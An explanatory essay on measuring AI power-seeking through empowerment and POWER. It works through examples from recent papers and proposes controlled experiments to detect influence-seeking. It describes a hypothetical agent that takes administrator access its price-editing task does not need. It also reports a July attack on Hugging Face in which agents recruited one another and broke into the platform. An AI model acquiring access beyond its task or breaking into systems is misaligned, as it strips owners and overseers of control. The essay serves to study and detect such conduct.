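*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment can be high even when no goal is achievable. The paper is about the power of a person working with a robot, but the mathematics applies to any agent. In its example, the person has three steps and four possible goals. Under the robot's first policy, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, but can't reach any goal. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, which gives an empowerment of 9 bits. Under the second policy, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any goal at any step. This allows only 13 possible histories, including the one in which nothing happens, which gives an empowerment of 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment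 would therefore choose the first policy.

An outcome can reveal a person's goal even when the person can't achieve it, so measuring how much it reveals doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals and achieves the intended one 90% of the time, and otherwise nothing happens. The outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. If someone rewires the controls so that trying for either goal produces the other one instead, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that a guarantee must be based on the probability of achieving each goal. This requires a list of goals, much as POWER requires a set of reward functions.

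An agent's own score also doesn't show whether other people have lost influence. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek POWER disempower others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the generated environments.

### Having influence, using it and seeking more

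Suppose an agent has to correct one price in an online shop. With an editor's account it can leave the shop in any of 16 states, worth 4 bits, and with an administrator's account in any of 1,024, worth 10 bits. Three agents could end up with the same empowerment:

| What happened | Empowerment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gave the agent an administrator's account | 10 bits | It has influence |
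| Only administrators can change prices, so the agent logged in as one | 10 bits | It uses influence for the task |
| An editor's account was enough, but the agent obtained administrator access anyway | 10 bits | It may be seeking more than the task requires |

The cases differ in what the task required and what the agent did to get access, so no measure of its final influence can distinguish them. The increase from 4 bits to 10 doesn't distinguish the last two cases either, if both agents started with an editor's account.

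A controlled comparison could test for power-seeking. Researchers could run the same task with and without the offer of a permission the agent doesn't need, then run a version in which it does need the permission. They could also offer an equally prominent option that gives no influence, such as a new colour scheme. Suppose the agent takes administrator access in 95% of runs when it needs it and in 30% when it doesn't, but changes the colour scheme in only 5%. The gap between 30% and 5% would suggest that something about the access makes the agent more likely to take it.

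This still wouldn't prove that the agent values power. The model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes sometimes picked up a useless key, probably because keys are usually useful. An agent might also take a permission in case it needs it later. To test these explanations, researchers could tell the agent that its current access is enough and require extra steps to get the permission. They could also vary how much influence the permission provides, using empowerment to measure it. If the agent took a 10-bit permission much more often than a 5-bit one that looked equally useful for the task, that would be better evidence that it was seeking influence.

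### Deployed agents and real incidents

None of these studies applies empowerment or POWER to a deployed agent or to a real incident from 2026. Song and colleagues used benchmarks, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used constructed examples and simulations.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure of how much power users of deployed systems keep. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would by chance. With four possible goals, the chance rate would be 25%. If people achieve their goals 90% of the time, the KL divergence between the two rates is 1.37 bits, out of a maximum of 2. Someone would have to label each user's goal and whether they achieved it. The researchers also warn against training a system on this measure, because doing so would corrupt the measure.

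The July attack on Hugging Face would be a difficult test for EELMA. Song and colleagues note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, and the agents in that attack recruited one another. Breaking into the platform would probably score highly because it opened up many new states. But METR asked why the agents wanted that access, and relied on their messages and reasoning to answer.
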